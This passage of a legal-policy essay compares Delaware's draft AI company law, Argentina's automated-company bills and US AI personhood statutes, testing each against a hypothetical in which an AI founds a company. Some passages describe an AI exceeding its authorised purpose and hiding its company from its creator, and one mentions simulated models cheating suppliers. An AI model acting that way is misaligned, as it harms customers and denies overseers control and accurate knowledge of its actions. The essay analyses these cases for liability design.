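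Suppose M is $500,000 and the AIC has $2 million in cash and no known debts, so it passes the arithmetical test. If its software then misses a tumour and a court awards the patient $10 million, the AIC can pay only $2 million. The draft protects the member from claims that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent, as long as the AIC was adequately capitalised when the harmful act happened, and the later judgment doesn't remove that protection.

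The patient could reply that $2 million was never enough for a medical business. She could also point to contingent liabilities, which are debts that arise only if something happens. The draft doesn't explain how to value them. If the AIC had a 1% chance of owing $10 million, its accountant might record $100,000, and the AIC would still pass. If the accountant recorded the full $10 million, the AIC would fail before anyone was hurt, and so would nearly every other AIC in a risky business.

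Another provision could help her much more. The member must keep adding capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor can enforce that duty on the AIC's behalf. After the $10 million judgment, the AIC would need assets of more than $10.5 million to pass the test again, so the member would have to add more than $8.5 million. Read literally, this duty would nearly make the member pay all the company's debts. But the draft also provides that a member isn't liable for those debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because it is the member. A court would have to decide which provision prevails, and it seems unlikely to adopt the literal reading, since the drafter meant to protect owners. Legislators should settle the question before they vote.

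Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez list three situations in which the member loses protection: failing to fund the AIC, using it for fraud and using it to wilfully violate the law. The draft contains a fourth, which matters most for a case like Orphan, Inc., because it makes the member liable for causing or allowing the AIC to do business that the member "knew or should have known" was outside the stated purpose.

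If Parent had put Orphan AI in charge of an AIC for licensing patents, selling medical software through it would have been outside the AIC's purpose. The AI agent must document every action in a signed record, and the member can inspect the records at any time. If Parent never looked, it would have trouble showing that it couldn't have known about the sales. This is a kind of negligence standard, but one that would be much easier for the patient to meet. She would only need to prove that Parent should have noticed a medical business, not that a careful firm would have foreseen one.

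The draft also helps her against the company. It presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and abilities, and that it intends the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. This resembles Ayres and Balkin's presumption about intention and would help her in the same way if the AI agent had lied to hospitals.

The draft's time limits are a weak point. If a dissolved AIC publishes a notice in a newspaper, most claims against it expire three years later, and a patient may learn of a missed tumour only after that. The member must keep the records, which aren't open to the public, for just two years after the test. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but doesn't require it.

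### Argentina's automated company

Argentina's government was more ambitious. Before the bill existed, deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger predicted that AI agents would produce 90% of GDP within ten years. El Cronista reports that he wanted Argentina to attract their companies early and earn revenue from hosting them. Current law doesn't let non-human agents form companies.

The bill, which the government sent to Congress on 29 May 2026, would replace a companies law in force since 1972. Most of it concerns ordinary businesses, but it would also create two company forms designed for software.

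The first is the automated company, which does business through algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees. According to Arbel, Goldstein and Salib in their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, Article 14 requires it to declare its automation in its charter and to put the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company is liable with its own assets for harm its AI agents cause. A lawyer at the advisory firm BDO told the Buenos Aires Herald that the law would be the first of its kind in the world.

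The other form is the decentralised autonomous operating company, a registered version of a DAO. Despite its name, it involves more people than the automated company. Article 260 requires its administrators to be human. Its founding document must name the person who sets it up (the promoter) and explain how the software ensures that only identified people can hold tokens. The company dissolves if it permanently loses access to the program that runs it, or if someone changes the program so that it no longer identifies the members.

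The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) points out that the promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. This liability protects early creditors, but it ends once the company is properly registered and takes over those obligations. A patient injured a year later would have no claim against the promoter on this ground, but might have one against an administrator who abused his powers or broke the law.

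Liability is less clear for an automated company. Legal commentators cited by The Next Web think that directors who set up or oversee an AI system are still responsible for its actions. That helps a victim only if there is such a director, and a company without humans would not have one. President Javier Milei promoted the reform as creating a "non-human corporation" in which human shareholders are optional.

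Other parts of the bill would make a hidden business easier to run. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* reports that a company whose charter doesn't specify a purpose could carry on any lawful activity. In Delaware, Orphan AI's move into medicine would breach the AIC's stated purpose, but an Argentine company's charter could allow it from the start. Single-member companies could also own other single-member companies, so a victim might have to trace a long chain of companies to find a person.

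### Milei and Harari

Milei argued for the reform in a Financial Times article on 4 June, to which Sturzenegger contributed. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* summarises his argument that AI acting on its own judgment in unpredictable conditions can't exist in business without limited liability. He cited the bZx DAO ruling as an example of what happens without it, and compared the reform to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602.

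Yuval Noah Harari replied four days later. Besides his warning about a master key, he argued that a country which granted AI legal status might become an "AI-state" governed by non-human corporations. He used the comparison with the East India Company against Milei, recalling that in 1619 the company burned the port of Jayakarta and went on to rule the region as a private empire. His most practical objection was that company law relies on people who can be prosecuted, and an AI can't go to prison.

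Milei replied in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026). His best argument is that legal personhood ties identifiable assets to an activity, which gives people harmed by it a company to sue. If AI-run businesses are riskier than others, their victims need this more. He adds that the East India Company was dangerous because the state gave it an army, territory and the right to make treaties, and that an Argentine company would have none of these.

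The answer about the East India Company is persuasive, but the answer about assets works only if the company has assets. Marval's summary mentions no minimum capital for an automated company. Knowing the company's name doesn't help a victim who wins $10 million in court if the company has no money to pay.

Milei also finds a contradiction in Harari's position. Harari worries that an AI will be reckless because nobody can punish it, but also describes bankruptcy as the equivalent of death for an AI, which would do anything to avoid it. Milei infers that AI-run firms may be more cautious than human ones. He is right that the two worries are in tension, but bankruptcy ends the company and not necessarily the software, which can start again elsewhere. An AI that would do anything to avoid bankruptcy might also cheat to stay solvent. In Andon Labs' simulations, several models cheated suppliers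 even when they were nowhere near bankruptcy.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objected that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. He wants developers to resist any illusion that their systems are quasi-persons with rights. This is a reasonable view about AI itself, but it doesn't quite address the bill. The bill makes the company a legal person and leaves the AI as something the company uses, just as a company can already own a laptop and follow the instructions it displays.

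Arbel and colleagues support Milei's general idea but criticise how he carries it out. They call the required name "a label, not a leash". A victim can make the company pay only if she knows which company's AI agents hurt her, and Arbel and colleagues find no registry of AI agents, digital keys or disclosure of owners in the bill. Their own A-corp would have all three.

Milei wrote in the Financial Times that ultimate beneficial owners would have to be disclosed, whereas Arbel and colleagues describe Article 14 as requiring only a declaration and a label. The two accounts may describe different parts of the reform, since the decentralised form requires identified token holders. Disclosure does little for a company with no shareholders, because it would have no owner to disclose.

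### The Argentine Senate and a rival bill

Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June, telling senators there was no reason to think that non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill then stalled until 11 August, when the governing party revived it (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

Much of the opposition was about provincial powers and had little to do with AI. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) describes a hearing at which registry officials from the provinces of La Pampa and La Rioja accused the government of taking over provincial powers. The senate of Corrientes province raised the same concern in its *Resolución Nº 14*. The dispute matters for AI-run companies because provincial registries are among the few bodies that could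 check who is behind one. According to Marval, the bill would bar registries from issuing rules that restrict the new law or add conditions to it. A registrar might therefore have no power to demand extra proof of identity from automated companies.

On 20 August, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government would change the provisions on automated companies. Patricia Bullrich, the governing party's leader in the Senate, promised much firmer responsibility for these companies, with human beings ("responsables físicos") answerable for them. The newspaper concluded that a company with no human participation was now ruled out.

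But Bullrich also said that the management body would need at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. A company is a legal person, so the responsible party for one AI-run company could be a second AI-run company, and the victim would still have no human to hold liable. The same problem arises with British LLPs, whose members can all be companies. Unless the final wording requires a human being somewhere in the chain, the concession may achieve very little. When Bullrich announced the change, the bill was still in the General Legislation Committee, and senators expected several more weeks of debate.

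A rival bill in the lower house starts from the principle that every company needs an identifiable human being who lives in Argentina. Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* would still allow automated companies with limited liability, on these conditions:

- A human compliance officer answers for the lawful operation of the AI system. If the post stays empty for more than 30 days, the administrators and members who tolerated this become personally liable for debts that arise during the vacancy.
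- Companies above a certain size or level of risk must insure against harm that their systems cause to outsiders.
- The company keeps records from which a court can reconstruct important automated decisions.

If nobody can identify a DAO's owners or human contact, the bill also imposes unlimited personal liability on whoever actually governed the software or benefited from it. The word "benefited" is useful because a creator can hide control more easily than a stream of payments. But it could also cover people who merely received some money, so courts would have to decide how much benefit makes someone liable.

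Under the bill, registries would have to process applications from low-risk companies within 24 working hours, and any application they didn't answer in time would be approved automatically. This would provide the speed Sturzenegger wants, but only for applicants who identify the company's owners.

### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Well before the present debate, a 2022 Idaho statute provided that AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" shall "not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". North Dakota changed its general definition of "person" in 2023 so that it "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". In 2024 Utah provided that a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, bodies of water, plants, weather and several other things.

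The lists show that legislators were thinking about rivers and animals, for which campaigners had sought legal rights, at least as much as about software. None of the three statutes clearly prevents an AI-run company, because Bayern's method does not require a state to treat software as a person. A court in Boise could accept that an AI is not a legal person and still let the LLC it runs own a warehouse.

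A court could read the statutes more broadly and refuse to recognise a company that exists only to give software legal powers. Utah's ban on recognising personhood "in" AI best supports that reading. But companies with employees and shareholders also use software to make decisions, and the statutes provide no test for when a company becomes a disguise for its software.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and deny them legal personhood. It would also bar them from serving as a company's officer, director or manager and from owning property, including financial accounts and intellectual property. Anything an AI produces or manages would belong to the people or organisations responsible for it, and its owner or user, or in some cases its developer, would be responsible for any harm it caused. The bill went to a House committee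 and will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before the session ends on 31 December 2026. A similar Missouri bill failed in 2025.

Manfred's company, Aineko LLC, is registered in Ohio. The bill would stop Manfred from holding office in the company, but Justice Conder could name himself as manager and approve whatever Manfred proposed. Enforcing the ban would require finding out whether a human manager actually makes the decisions, which a state register can't show.

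### How the proposals would treat Orphan, Inc.

The table leaves out the three personhood statutes because they don't regulate companies. The column for Argentina's automated company describes the May bill, before the changes Bullrich announced.

| | Delaware AIC | Argentina: automated company | Argentina: decentralised company | Argentina: rival bill's automated company | Ohio HB 469 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
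| Who owns it | One Delaware company | Human shareholders optional, according to Milei | Identified token holders | Its members, with major owners identified | People or organisations, never an AI |
| Who decides | AI agent | Algorithms or AI agents | Software, with human administrators | Software, wholly or partly | A human must hold any management post |
| Who is named | The member and a human representative | Accounts conflict on owners | Promoter, administrators and members | Owners and a human compliance officer | No new register |
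| What capital | A minimum set by the Secretary of State | No minimum reported | No minimum reported | Insurance for larger or riskier firms | No minimum |
| Who pays | The AIC, and in some cases its member | The company, and perhaps a supervising director | The company, the promoter for early debts, and administrators for misconduct | The company, its insurer and the compliance officer | The AI's owner or user, and sometimes its developer |
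| Who can stop it | The member, the Secretary of State or a court | A court | A court, or loss of access to the software | A court | A court |

None of these laws would reliably have stopped Orphan AI from founding a company. Delaware's committee would have rejected an application that Parent hadn't signed, but the AIC is optional, so Orphan AI could still have tried to set up an ordinary LLC there or elsewhere. Ohio's ban would have made the arrangement unlawful without giving the registrar a way to detect it. Argentina's original bill would have made the founding easier, since it comes closest to the legal change Fagan assumed.

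The laws differ more in what they would do for the patient afterwards. Under the May bill in Argentina, she could sue Orphan, Inc. and collect whatever it had left. The August changes would also let her sue a responsible party, but that would help only if the party had money, and it could be another empty company. The rival bill's compulsory insurance would probably help her more, because diagnostic software should count as high-risk and an insurer can pay when the company can't. But Orphan, Inc. would have to register and buy the policy, and it may do neither, since it is already hiding from its creator.

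Ohio's bill would do the most to link Parent to the company's profits and liabilities. If the profits belong to whoever is responsible for the AI, Parent owns them, and if the AI's owner or user is responsible for harm, the patient can claim against Parent as well. Parent could then not take the money and leave the debts in the company. The patient would still have to trace Orphan AI to Parent, and the bill creates no register to help her.

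Delaware's draft would give her the clearest path to compensation if Parent had chosen to run Orphan AI inside an AIC. She could find Parent's name on the public certificate, use the signed records to show that the company had strayed into medicine, and argue that Parent should have known. But in Fagan's story, Parent thought it was running a patent-search tool, so it would have had no reason to apply for an AIC.
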